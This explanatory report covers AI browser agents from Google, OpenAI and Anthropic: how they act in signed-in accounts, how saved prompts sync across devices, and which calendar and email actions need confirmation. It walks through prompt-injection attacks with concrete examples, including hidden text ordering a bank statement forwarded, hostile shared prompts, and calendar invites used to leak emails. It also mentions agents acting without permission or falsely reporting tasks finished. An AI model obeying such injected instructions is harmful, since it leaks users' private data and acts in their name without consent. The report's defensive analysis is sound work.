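# AI assistants in web browsers: saved prompts, actions in signed-in accounts, and confirmation for calendar and messaging actions

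## What is a browser assistant that acts for you, and what can it reach?

A browser assistant is an AI model that reads web pages and can act on them for the user. Some assistants are part of the browser, as Gemini is in Google's Chrome; others are extensions, small programs that the user adds to a browser. Early assistants mostly answered questions. A user could open a long article or a few product pages and get a summary or comparison in a panel beside the page. Over 2025 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and their competitors added the ability to click, type and move from site to site, so an assistant can now also book a table, send a message or put an event in a calendar.

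Google calls this mode auto browse. *The new era of browsing*, Google's launch post, describes it as a step beyond autofill, which enters a saved address or card number into a form. The user describes a result, such as quotes from local plumbers, and Gemini picks the sites, pages and fields, whereas autofill relies on the user to find the form and click the field. Google's testers used auto browse to schedule appointments, collect tax documents, file expense reports and check whether they had paid their bills. Users can also save an instruction as a named Skill in Chrome and run it again later.

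### How the assistant carries out a task

A task starts with a typed request. According to Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini first shows a plan, which the user checks before clicking a start button. Chrome then passes the current page to the model, which picks an action, such as clicking a button marked "Book". Chrome performs the action, and the model reads the changed page before picking the next one. This loop runs until the model treats the task as complete, the user stops it, or it reaches a step that needs the user. Some of these steps require a confirmation, in which Chrome shows the pending action and waits for approval. Others require a takeover, in which the user performs the step.

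According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, the company's Claude in Chrome extension uses a "scripting" permission to read the text of a page and a separate "debugger" permission to click, type and take screenshots. Google's Auto Browse works on the page in much the same way. Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, says it simulates mouse and keyboard input in dedicated tabs, which Chrome marks with an icon.

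The assistant needs the loop because nobody can write out the whole task in advance. It can't know whether a restaurant has a table at eight until it searches, and a form may turn out to have a second page. Each page therefore influences what the assistant does next, and most of those pages were written by people the user doesn't know.

The assistant can also make ordinary mistakes in this loop. Google warns on its help page that Gemini may click the wrong link, order something without permission, or report a task as finished when it is not. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* cites a test by the technology site The Verge in which none of several AI browsers' agents performed complex tasks reliably. The Verge ran that test in December 2025, before auto browse came out, so it is weak evidence about products a year later.

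Jacobs writes that users do not need to monitor auto browse, because Chrome alerts them when a task ends or when it needs permission. On the help page, Google calls monitoring the most important protection and says its safeguards are not meant to replace it. These statements are hard to reconcile. Much of the appeal of auto browse is that the user can do something else while it works, but a wrong click on "Send" has the same effect whether or not anyone is watching.

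### Whose click is it?

The model runs on Google's servers, but the clicks happen in the user's own browser. Jacobs reports that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers for Gemini to process, and that Google may keep some page content in the user's activity log, depending on privacy settings. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, calls auto browse "cloud-based", which is accurate only for the model.

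It matters where the clicks happen because websites recognise people through their browsers. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The website checks the cookie and treats the request as coming from the person who logged in. This is called a signed-in session. An assistant's click sends the same cookie from the same browser, so the website can't use the session to tell it from the user's own click. A website can look for signs of automation, such as unnaturally fast typing, but this is guesswork and separate from the login check. In the user's browsing history, Chrome shows a Gemini icon next to the sites that the assistant visited.

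Cookies are valuable for the same reason. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left*, an article on the closure of OpenAI's browser, passes on the advice to treat cookie and session files as sensitive, since they may give access to signed-in accounts. A thief would have to copy those files out of the browser, but an assistant doesn't need to because it already works inside the browser.

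OpenAI makes a Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent. Its user guide, *Codex Chrome extension*, recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in state, and gives LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail as examples. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex for Chrome*, writes that the agent operates with the user's "full Chrome identity", which includes cookies, access tokens and the passwords that Chrome fills in. For public pages, OpenAI recommends a separate browser inside the Codex app, which does not use the Chrome profile. The same model with the same instructions can reach far less there, because it has no access to the accounts open in Chrome.

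OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", always-on agents that the company introduced in September, each with its own cloud computer. A browser on that computer would have none of the user's cookies until someone signed in.

Signing out of a website does not necessarily keep auto browse out of the account, because with the user's permission it can log in using Google Password Manager. Google says that the password manager does not share the passwords with Gemini, which protects the user if the model leaks what it has read. This does little to limit what Gemini can do in the account, because once the site is logged in, Gemini can click without needing the password. Users can see the sites where they have given this permission, and remove any of them, in the password manager's settings.

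### Two routes to a calendar or mailbox

If a user asks Gemini to add a dentist's appointment to Google Calendar, Gemini can do so through a connected app, a service that the assistant reads and changes over a direct software link. The user turns the link on in Gemini's settings. Gemini sends Calendar a request with a title, a date and perhaps a list of guests, and Calendar creates the event, with no web page involved. Google's launch post gives a longer example, in which Gemini finds an old email about a conference, uses Google Flights to recommend a flight, and drafts a message telling colleagues the arrival time.

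The other route is a page action, meaning a click, keystroke or form submission on a website. To add an event this way, Gemini opens the calendar in a tab, clicks the new-event button, types the details and clicks "Save". This requires only a tab in which the user is signed in, not a connection to the Calendar app.

Disconnecting Calendar in Gemini's settings removes the direct link, but the assistant can still reach Calendar through its web page. Google states on the help page that Gemini in Chrome can use a broad range of sites for its tasks, even if the user has not connected the related apps. The same page lists organising calendar schedules and drafting communications among the things auto browse can do.

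The user can also stop Gemini from reaching the calendar through its web page by turning off the Chrome setting "Let Gemini browse for you", but this ends auto browse on every site. Signing out of the calendar also works, unless the user has allowed Gemini to sign back in. OpenAI's extension has a narrower control, a blocklist of domains that the agent should not use.

The routes differ in how much information the software has about an action before it happens. A request to a connected app names the operation, so a program can detect that it will create an event and invite two people. A click on a web page specifies only a position on the screen, so the software has to infer from the page what the button will do. Asking the user to confirm at the right moment is therefore harder when the assistant acts through web pages.

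ChatGPT has the same two routes. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex can switch between plugins, which are its connected apps, and Chrome, which it uses when it needs a signed-in page. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that let ChatGPT find emails and update events. Someone who also keeps iCloud open in a Chrome tab may have given ChatGPT two ways into the same calendar, and would have to manage each in a different place.

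In a newer arrangement, some websites offer tools directly to an agent that visits the page, so the agent can call a function instead of looking for a button. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these tools need no separate connection, and each is available only on the page that provides it. OpenAI currently supports them in the desktop app's built-in browser but not in Chrome.

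### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or invitation that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions the user has authorized.

An assistant that fails this way is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it holds for someone else. Suppose a user asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail, and a message from a stranger contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The stranger cannot open the mailbox and so relies on the assistant's access. If the assistant follows the order, the mail service receives a valid request from the account holder's own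 browser and sends the statement. The attack requires no stolen password and no flaw in the mail service.

Google warns on its help page that a malicious instruction could make the agent post private information from emails on a public website, or send Gmail messages to an external service without the user's knowledge. The Decoder mentions a case in which someone injected instructions into Gemini through a calendar entry.

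An assistant also weakens the separation that browsers normally enforce between sites. Code on a shopping page cannot read the Gmail tab next to it, but an assistant that works across tabs can read both and type information from one into the other. Google tells users to be extra watchful when auto browse uses connected apps in the same chat, probably because the assistant can then access private mail while it reads pages that anyone could have written.

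### Who has these features in December 2026

Google has released auto browse slowly, by device, country and subscription. It began as a desktop preview for US subscribers to two paid plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, on 28 January 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). The same subscribers got it on Android phones in the US on 18 August, when Dsilva (2026) announced the release for Google in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*. Google had announced the Android version in May, the month McNeal gives for it, but did not release it then.

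Auto browse reached India next, in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, found it available there on desktop and Android to Pro and Ultra subscribers whose devices were set to English. On 3 December Jacob Bank, a Google vice-president, announced that subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India would get it too. McNeal points out that Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories, so subscribers in nearly all of them still don't have the feature. Google also excluded iPhones and iPads when it described the feature's limits in July.

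More people have the version of Gemini in Chrome that reads and summarises than have auto browse. Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* reports that Google brought that version to India, New Zealand and Canada in March 2026, with links to Gmail and Calendar. A user in Canada could therefore have had a connected calendar but not auto browse.

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, with an agent that could use the sites where the user was already signed in. It announced the browser's retirement on 9 July 2026, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August. OpenAI had already launched a Codex extension for Chrome on 7 May (MacRumors, *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension*, 2026).

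On 15 October OpenAI upgraded its ChatGPT extension for Chrome. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) describes two levels of access. In the ordinary Chat mode, ChatGPT can read the user's open tabs. In Work mode, meant for longer tasks, it can also control them, which lets it send messages, fill out forms or add events to a calendar. OpenAI's guide *Using your computer and browser*, already online in August, told users that ChatGPT could fill out forms in their regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they were signed in, so the change was smaller than the headlines suggested.

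The extension is available on every ChatGPT plan, while auto browse requires a paid plan. The extension also runs in Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, though it needs the ChatGPT desktop app to control the browser. According to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), ChatGPT asks for permission before using each new website, and the user can allow one site or all of them. This permission covers a whole site, so it is much broader than confirming a single message or event.

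Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that sits in a side panel and can read, click and type. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes its own browser, Comet, which is built on Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome and Edge also use. In September, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that browser control in Comet now uses up credits, which annoyed people who already paid for a subscription. At the end of November, CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reported a lawsuit by two users who accuse Perplexity of collecting the addresses of pages they visited after they had switched the collection off.

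## How does a saved prompt run, and what travels to your other devices?

Google added saved prompts, which it calls Skills, to Gemini in Chrome on 14 April 2026. Before then, someone who wanted vegan substitutes for several recipes had to enter the same request on each page, as Ismail (2026) explains for Google in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*.

### Making and running a Skill

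The quickest way to make a Skill is to save a prompt that has just worked. The user types a request such as "summarize this page" and, once Gemini answers, clicks "Save this prompt as a skill". According to eWeek's *Chrome’s New ‘Skills’ Feature Lets You Save AI Prompts Across Tabs*, this link appears just under the response, and users can also save older prompts from their chat history. The user then names the Skill and can edit its text before saving.

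A user can also write a Skill from scratch. According to Google's help page *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*, the user opens the Gemini panel, types a forward slash, clicks "Add Skill" and enters a name and a prompt. Typing a slash also opens the list of saved Skills. When the user picks one and presses Enter, Gemini reads the page in the active tab and applies the saved prompt to it. The user can add other open tabs, for instance to compare the specifications of three laptops on three shop pages.

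A Skill contains only a description of what the user wants, so it resembles a text shortcut more than a recorded macro, which repeats a fixed series of clicks and fails when a button moves. Because the model works out the steps again on each page, a Skill can run on pages its author has never seen, but the author can't be sure what it will do there.

Google also supplies ready-made Skills, more than 50 at launch according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some break down a product's ingredients, for example, or pick a gift that fits a budget. A user can add one to the saved list and rewrite its prompt. The page for managing Skills has buttons to edit a Skill, delete it, or copy its instructions as plain text. In the edit window, a pencil icon makes the instructions "more robust", presumably by having Gemini rewrite them.

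According to the help page in June 2026, users had to be at least 18 and have a personal Google account, a Mac, Windows computer or Chromebook Plus, and the latest version of Chrome, with Gemini turned on and the language set to US English. These requirements match the limits Ismail gave in April, so Google had added no languages in the first two months. It is less clear whether Skills work on phones. Gemini in Chrome reached Android phones in the US in August, and the summary in Sood (2026), *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, lists page summaries, links to Google apps, image tools and auto browse, but not Skills.

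Google's documents conflict on whether Skills must be turned on for work accounts. According to the help page, an administrator must enable them, but *Turn your AI prompts into one-click tools using skills in Chrome* (2026), a May notice to business customers, describes them as on by default with no separate control.

### One Skill on two pages

Suppose a user often finds talks she wants to attend with a colleague, Ruth. She saves a Skill named "Add event" with the text "Find the event on this page, add it to my calendar, and email the details to Ruth." Google advertises Skills for tasks like this. Ismail gives adding a calendar event and sending an email as examples of actions that a Skill can lead to and that Chrome asks the user to confirm first. Search Engine Journal describes a similar saved prompt that reads a page, compares it with two other tabs and drafts an email through a connected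 app.

The user first runs the Skill, by typing a slash and pressing Enter, on a library's page about a public lecture. The page has one title, one date, one time and one room. Gemini sends Calendar a request to create the event, and the user confirms. Gemini then finds Ruth's address in the user's mail and writes a short message, and the user confirms again. The Skill saves the user a few minutes of copying.

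A week later she runs it on a page about a workshop that has moved from 14 to 21 January. The banner at the top still shows the old date, and the new one is in a paragraph further down. A line at the bottom reads "Coming with a colleague? Send the details to our bookings desk", followed by an address at a domain she has never seen.

The Skill's text assumes one date and names Ruth without giving her address, so Gemini has to decide two things the user didn't consider when she wrote it. It might pick the date in the banner because it is more prominent, add both dates, or ask. It might write to Ruth, the bookings desk, or both. The bookings address could be genuine, or an attacker could have put it there hoping that assistants will send mail to it, and the page could have exactly the same wording in either case.

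If she had typed the request again, she would probably have read the page first and written "the one on the 21st". People adjust a request to what is in front of them without noticing, and a saved prompt loses that adjustment. This matters little when the Skill only produces a summary, because a poor summary stays in a side panel and affects nobody else, but the event Skill can make Ruth turn up on the wrong evening.

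A better-written Skill would include Ruth's full address and instructions for Gemini to write only to her and to ask when a page has more than one date. This should prevent most accidental mistakes. It gives much less protection against prompt injection, because Chrome does not enforce these instructions. Each extra tab the user adds to the run also brings in text by another author.

### What Chrome copies

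Saved Skills are available on any desktop device where the user is signed in to Chrome, according to Ismail. In Chromium's source code, *skill specifics.proto* (2026) defines the record that passes between a device and Google's sync service. Each Skill's record contains an identifier, a name, an emoji icon, the prompt, a description, the times it was created and last changed, and a version number for the format. It also records whether the Skill comes from Google, from the user, or from the user's edit of one of Google's. Chromium's definition of a Skill inside the browser (2026) has nearly the same fields.

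Neither definition has a field for permissions. Even if the user has approved twenty emails to Ruth on her office computer, the Skill that arrives on her home laptop contains no record of those approvals. Chrome could still store some permissions outside the Skill and copy them separately.

| | Part of the synced Skill? | On the next device |
|---|---|---|
| Name, icon, description, instructions | Yes | The same as on the first device |
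| Approval of an earlier event or email | No | No documented carry-over |
| Permission to sign in to a site with a saved password | No | Undocumented |
| Connected apps | No | Probably the same, since the user connects them to Gemini Apps as a whole |
| Signed-in sessions | No | Whichever accounts are open in that browser |
| Extra tabs from an earlier run | No | The user selects tabs again |

The same Skill can act on different accounts on different devices, depending on which account is signed in. If the office browser has the user's work calendar open and the laptop has the family calendar open, a Skill that works through the calendar's web page will add a workshop to the work calendar at the office and to the family calendar on the laptop.

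Chromium's *skills sync bridge* (2026) syncs changes to Skills between devices. When the user adds, edits or deletes a Skill, Chrome changes its local copy and sends the change to the sync service. A second device that receives an edit updates its own copy immediately, and this part of the code has no step for the user to review the new text. Deletions sync the same way.

When a user turns off sync, Chrome removes every Skill from that device, but the user's other devices keep theirs. This is because Chrome labels the removals as coming from the sync service and so does not send them back. A user can remove a bad Skill everywhere by deleting it while sync is on.

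The code also allows for future kinds of Skill that contain more than a prompt and a description. If a browser doesn't support a Skill's kind, it leaves the Skill out of the user's list but keeps its sync data. Future Skills could therefore sync more between devices than the fields in these files, which date from March and July 2026.

### Other things that Google calls skills

On 30 September 2026 Google added a feature also called skills to the Gemini app, its general chatbot. Tokuno (2026) announced it in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* as the replacement for Gems, customised versions of Gemini that each had a separate chat window. These skills first appeared in Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks (Li, 2026, *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access*). Users call them with a slash too. Existing Gems would become skills on 17 November,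 according to a notice that Android Authority found in the Google app.

Skills in the Gemini app are available to far more people than Skills in Chrome. Digital Trends' *Google Gemini now lets you turn repeated workflows into reusable Skills* reports that Google released the app's skills to adults worldwide, including those who don't pay. Someone who uses Chrome in Spanish could have skills in the app but not qualify for them in the browser.

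According to Droid Life's *Google Launches Skills and I'm Realizing the Huge Potential* (2026), a skill in the app can also refer to documents and images, and users can stack several skills on one task. Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, imagines a chain in which one skill does research, a second turns the findings into a digest in the user's own style, and a third sends the digest to colleagues through Gmail. An error in the research would pass through two more skills before reaching those colleagues.

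It is unclear whether a skill saved in the app also appears in Chrome. In July, the skill record in Chromium's code had no field for an attached file, so a skill that depends on a PDF would not have fit. Until Google clarifies this, it is safer to treat the two lists as separate and to check both after correcting or deleting a skill.

Google also uses the word "skill" in products for companies. In Gemini Enterprise, a skill is a package that can include scripts and files as well as a prompt, according to Google's *Create and manage skills*. Advice about a "Gemini skill" may therefore be about something that can do much more than a saved prompt in Chrome.

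### Running without the user

A Chrome Skill runs when the user picks it and presses Enter, so somebody is at the computer when it starts. Gemini Spark doesn't require anyone to be there. Since 30 July 2026, Spark has been able to use the user's own Chrome, with permission, including logged-in accounts and saved passwords. Google's announcement, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026), gives scheduling apartment viewings and starting a flight booking as examples. Spark hands payments back to the user. The integration began in the US.

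Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes a task as what the user wants, a schedule as when it should happen, and a skill as how to do it. The user can name the skill that a task should use, but Spark can also apply a skill by itself when it seems relevant. A saved instruction can therefore take effect without the user choosing it. For example, if the user has forgotten that her event skill always writes to Ruth, Ruth may get a message that the user didn't expect to send.

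A scheduled task can start at a set time or in response to an event. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of drafting a reply whenever the user's manager emails an action item. Event triggers give other people some influence over when a task runs. If the user asked Spark to process every emailed invitation with her event skill, any stranger could start a run by sending an invitation, and Spark would read the stranger's text during that run.

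Spark can work in two browsers. The local browser is the user's own Chrome, where Spark can reach every site the user is signed in to if the computer is awake and Chrome is running. The remote browser runs on Google's computers and has separate cookies, which Google saves for later sessions. If a site there asks for a login, the task pauses until the user takes over and signs in. Spark may still be signed in the next time.

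If the user closes her laptop halfway through a task, Spark may carry on in the remote browser. Many people would close the lid to stop a misbehaving program, but here that may only move the work to another machine. Clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing, but Gemini then looks for another way to continue, which may be the remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box.

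Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs to browse on a particular device, which suggests that this permission does not travel with the account. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before every browsing task, but it asks before it has opened the pages. In the workshop example, the user would have agreed to the plan before either the user or Spark had seen the second date or the unfamiliar address. Spark is designed to ask again before certain actions, such as sending a message.

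Requiring confirmation can delay a scheduled run when the user is away. If Spark pauses at three in the morning, the work waits until the user wakes up, which partly defeats the purpose of scheduling it. Users therefore have a reason to prefer schedules that never require confirmation. Google advises against scheduling anything sensitive and warns that a user who is offline while a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

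Testing a schedule first helps only up to a point. Google recommends a "Run now" command for this, but it only shows how the instructions work on today's pages and mail. The user could test her event skill on the library's lecture, find no mistakes, and schedule it for every Friday. The workshop page, which her test didn't cover, might then turn up in the fifth week.

Turning Spark off pauses its schedules without deleting them, and turning it back on resumes them automatically. A user who turned Spark off because of one bad schedule, then turned it on months later to try something else, would also restart the bad schedule.

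### Mistakes that repeat

If a saved prompt contains a mistyped address, an email goes to the wrong person every time the prompt runs, rather than once as with an ordinary prompt. Synchronisation copies the mistake to every computer that has the Skill. Suppose the user adds Ruth's address to her event Skill but leaves out a letter. Chrome copies the new text to her laptop, and from then on somebody else may receive the details of each event she plans to attend. Chromium's record holds only the current text of a Skill, so it contains no earlier version to compare or restore.

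Such an error can also go unnoticed for longer, because people who run a Skill mainly see its name instead of the wording they would see if they typed the request each time. A Skill called "Add event" looks the same in the menu before and after the edit.

Copied prompts are a more serious risk, because their author may be hostile. People already exchange prompts on forums and in newsletters, and Chrome's copy button makes sharing them easy. A forty-line prompt for organising events could contain, in the middle, an instruction to send a copy of every message to an outside address. If someone reads only the first few lines before pasting the prompt into a Skill, every later run will include that instruction.

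This attack is harder to detect than ordinary prompt injection. A safeguard may detect that an instruction hidden on a web page conflicts with what the user asked for. But the model receives the text of a Skill as the user's own request, so sending the copy would pass a check on whether the action fits that request. The main remaining protection would then be the confirmation before each email, which works only if the user reads the list of recipients.

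Instructions that an AI model writes raise a milder form of the same problem. Pathak asked the Gemini app for a skill that proofreads his drafts, and it produced detailed instructions that went well beyond his request. This is convenient, and harmless for proofreading. But in a skill that sends email, an added line about who should receive the message could matter a lot, and a user who saves the skill without reading it won't know the line is there.

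These concerns become more pressing when people share skills. Digital Trends reported in September that Gemini app users would be able to share skills with each other within weeks. For companies, Google's *Manage skills* describes a Gemini Enterprise setting that lets an administrator require approval before employees share a skill. A private user who pastes a stranger's prompt into Chrome has to review it themselves.

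Chrome also syncs corrections, so once the user notices the missing letter and fixes it on one computer, the corrected text reaches the others. She can also delete the Skill from all of them by deleting it on one. Neither change affects emails already sent, and she would have to go through her sent mail to find out who received them.

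## Which actions need your confirmation?

Chrome should ask before Gemini emails Ruth, because Google's help page for auto browse lists sending a message as a step to confirm. Google handles some other sensitive steps differently. It wants users to make payments themselves, give a lasting permission for sign-ins, and expect some requests to be refused.

### What Google lists for auto browse

Gemini can fill a shopping basket and enter the delivery address, but it may then ask the user to take over and place the order. Google's other examples of takeover are accepting terms of service and creating an account. The user goes to the task's tab, clicks "Take over task", completes the step and hands the task back. Google probably leaves these steps to the user because each one commits them to a payment or an agreement.

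In late August 2026 Google gave these examples of steps to confirm:

- starting a task
- sending communications
- modifying the user's data
- submitting web forms
- scheduling events
- opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data

Permission to sign in with Google Password Manager lasts until the user removes it, so Gemini may sign in to the same site months later without asking for permission again. Google says Gemini has safeguards to help it recognise and refuse harmful requests, such as tasks that may break Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Google describes no way for the user to approve such a task anyway.

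One errand can involve several of these steps. To book a hotel, Gemini needs confirmation before it submits a form, and then the user must take over to accept the terms and pay. Some entries on the confirmation list are very broad. A search box is technically a web form, and marking an email as read modifies the user's data. If Chrome requested confirmation before every search, auto browse would be slower than doing the job by hand, so some part of the system has to determine which forms and changes need confirmation.

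In April 2026, Google's confirmation list did not include starting a task. By 27 July, Google had added that and the plan review. The August version has the same list.

The plan gives the user an early chance to catch a misunderstanding. It is a weak check on where personal information goes because, according to Google, Gemini chooses the sites and may share the user's information with them. Someone who approves a plan to collect quotes from local plumbers may not know which plumbers will get her phone number. Chrome should ask again before Gemini submits each quote form, and that request is more useful because Gemini has picked the site by then.

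### "Aims to ask" and "will ask"

Google describes some of these safeguards more firmly than others. Its help page says that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation and "may ask" the user to take over. Only the password request is described without a hedge, as Gemini "asks for your permission". This is probably because the password manager is ordinary software, which can hold back a password until the user agrees. Confirmation before sending an email is harder to guarantee, because the system first has to recognise that a click will send one.

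Google made a firmer promise when it launched Skills. Ismail wrote that a Skill "will ask for confirmation" before actions such as adding an event or sending an email. But Ismail also explained that Skills use the same safeguards as other prompts in Gemini in Chrome, so "will" doesn't reflect a stronger mechanism, and the more cautious wording is safer for users to rely on.

Google warns that Gemini might make purchases without permission, even though the user is supposed to take over for payment. It also warns that Gemini might ask the user to take over a step it can normally do itself.

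Both documents give only examples, introduced with "like" or "such as". Chrome may also ask for confirmation of actions that neither document names, but users can't count on it. Google names only two or three of about ten email and calendar actions.

### Reading, drafting and sending email

Google's list of actions that need confirmation does not include reading email. The closest item is opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Many mailboxes contain bank statements and test results, but Google doesn't say whether a mailbox counts. A user who connects Gmail grants access once, in settings. It is safest to assume that Gemini can then read mail during a task without asking each time. Reading changes little in the mailbox, but it gives the model private text that a later step could disclose.

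Drafting is also missing from the list, though Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes how the side panel drafts emails using information from the current page. A saved draft could count as modified data, so Google's wording leaves it unclear whether drafting needs confirmation. Asking for confirmation would achieve little, since nobody else sees a draft, but a finished draft on Gmail's web page is still risky because one click sends it.

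Sending is the clearest case, because both the help page and Ismail's post include it. Google doesn't mention replying or forwarding, but both send a communication, so the same entry should cover them. The user has different things to check in each, since a reply-all may reach people she has forgotten about, while a forwarded message contains text somebody else wrote, often with attachments and older messages underneath. Google describes no extra step for forwarding.

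Mail forwarding rules are harder to classify. Many mail services let the user create a rule that forwards incoming messages to another address. Creating the rule sends nothing immediately, so it fits the entry for modifying data better than the one for sending communications. But one careless approval could expose every message that arrives afterwards. Google does not mention forwarding rules in either document.

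### Creating, changing and deleting events

Both of Google's lists include creating a calendar event, which appears as "scheduling events" on the help page and as adding an event in Ismail's post. Google does not mention reading a calendar or reading email.

Google's list has no separate entry for changing or deleting a calendar event. Both modify the user's data, so Chrome should ask for confirmation, but that depends on how it applies this broad category. Google had named deletion a year earlier, in a document about Gemini's defences in other products.

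Google doesn't mention inviting people either. If Gemini adds guests while creating an event, the confirmation for the event should cover them, provided the user sees the guest list. It is less clear whether adding a guest to an existing event needs confirmation. This modifies data and usually sends a message, so two entries could apply, but neither describes it directly. Google also doesn't mention accepting an invitation, which tells the organiser that the user will come and may put the organiser's text in her calendar.

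The help page covers events that Gemini creates by clicking through a website. Ismail's promise is broader because a Skill can also create events through the connected Calendar app. Since Skills and typed prompts share the same safeguards, a typed request to the app should also require confirmation.

### Why an event can matter as much as an email

Adding a guest to a calendar event can also send a message, because the calendar service can send that person an invitation with the event's title, description, location and links. A hostile page could contain instructions for the assistant to create an event called "Project call", invite an outside address, and paste the user's last three emails into the description. The guest would receive those emails without anyone pressing "Send" in Gmail, so a safeguard that monitors only the mailbox would miss this.

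Invitations also put text in other people's accounts. A guest's calendar may display the description and a link to a supposed meeting, and the guest's assistant may read them later. Attackers have used calendar entries to give Gemini instructions.

An event without guests usually does less harm, but it isn't always private. On a shared calendar, colleagues may see the user marked as busy and book a meeting for another day. If the event has the wrong date, she may turn down something else she wanted to attend.

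These actions also differ in what remains after the user reverses them. Deleting a private reminder leaves nothing behind. Deleting an event with guests may remove it from their calendars, but the invitation email stays in their inboxes and a cancellation email may follow. Moving a meeting back to its original time restores the calendar, though some guests may have already changed their plans. The user may be able to recover a deleted event from the calendar's bin. A sent email can't be recalled, except within the few seconds that some services allow.

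Clicking "Save" on a calendar event can have a trivial or a permanent effect, depending on whether the event has guests. Google's entry for scheduling events doesn't make this distinction, so Chrome should ask you to confirm both a dentist's appointment and a client meeting.

In another product, a browser that runs on a remote computer, OpenAI bases confirmation on an action's consequences. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Under this rule, ChatGPT might save a private reminder without asking but should stop before inviting a client. The rule avoids needless requests and can cover actions that nobody thought to list. But it requires the model to predict an action's consequences, whereas Google's entry only requires the model to recognise that it is creating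 an event.

### How Google's promise grew

Google addressed deletion earlier, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), which covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Google Workspace, not Chrome. Google wrote that risky operations such as deleting a calendar event "may trigger" a request for confirmation. In its example, the user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and asks whether to go ahead, so one approval covers all three deletions.

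Google presented this confirmation as one of five added defences against prompt injection. Others filter out malicious instructions or remove suspicious links. The confirmation is meant to stop an operation from happening immediately or unnoticed, so it also serves as a check on ordinary mistakes.

When auto browse launched in January 2026, the press described its safeguards in two ways. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the user had to press the buy button when shopping and the post button when sharing on social media. The Decoder reported that auto browse would pause and ask for confirmation before a purchase or a post. The two accounts differ on whether Gemini completes the purchase or post itself once the user confirms.

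By April, Google had added sending communications and scheduling events to the help page's list of actions that need confirmation, and Ismail's post promised the same confirmations for Skills. By late July, Google had also added starting a task. Over thirteen months, it went from asking users to confirm the removal of an event to asking them to confirm messages, new events and tasks.

Google may have relaxed its rule for social media posts, if 9to5Google described the launch version correctly. The user must still take over for payments, but Google's current examples of takeover don't include posts. Posts seem to fit under sending communications, which Gemini can do once the user approves.

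### What other assistants ask about

OpenAI's Chrome extension mainly asks for permission to use websites. The user can agree to a single use, allow one site or allow all sites, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT s’installe un peu plus dans Google Chrome et prend les commandes*, which calls the last option the least prudent. In its June 2026 guide, OpenAI described a setting that stops ChatGPT from asking about websites, and labelled it an elevated risk. The user could not turn off requests to read the browser history in the same way. OKdiario reports that OpenAI promises on the extension's store page to ask before moving files.

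It is less clear whether the extension asks before it sends an email, because OpenAI's June guide does not list the actions that need confirmation. OpenAI does list them for the built-in browser of its desktop app, where it says ChatGPT asks before it sends messages, makes purchases, deletes data, changes account permissions or shares personal information. It also says that the website tools in that browser follow the same confirmation requirements as "other browser tasks". This suggests that the extension also asks before it sends an email, but these statements are not directly about the extension.

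Calendar events are not on that list, although one of OpenAI's examples for the October upgrade, according to Engadget, is filling out a form for a new dentist and then adding the appointment to a calendar. OpenAI may leave them out because an event without guests is easy to delete.

In another of OpenAI's examples, reported by NDTV Profit (2026), the user asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form and "stop before submitting". Users of any assistant can add such a line to a prompt or a Skill. It is worth adding, but as with any instruction in a saved prompt, the model may not follow it.

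Anthropic lets users of Claude in Chrome choose how often it asks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, there are three modes:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In the older version of the side panel, the user instead approves a plan that names the websites, and Claude works within it.
- In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each action for safety, blocks any that seem unsafe, and asks the user when it needs to. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking at every step.
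- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no automatic check reviews its actions.

Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, which Max, Ultra and Team subscribers already have, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. With default settings, Claude may therefore send an email without asking if its own check finds nothing wrong. In every mode, Claude needs the user's explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. Anthropic does not list sending messages or creating events among these actions, but it advises users to stay close, or switch to manual approval, for "messages sent as you".

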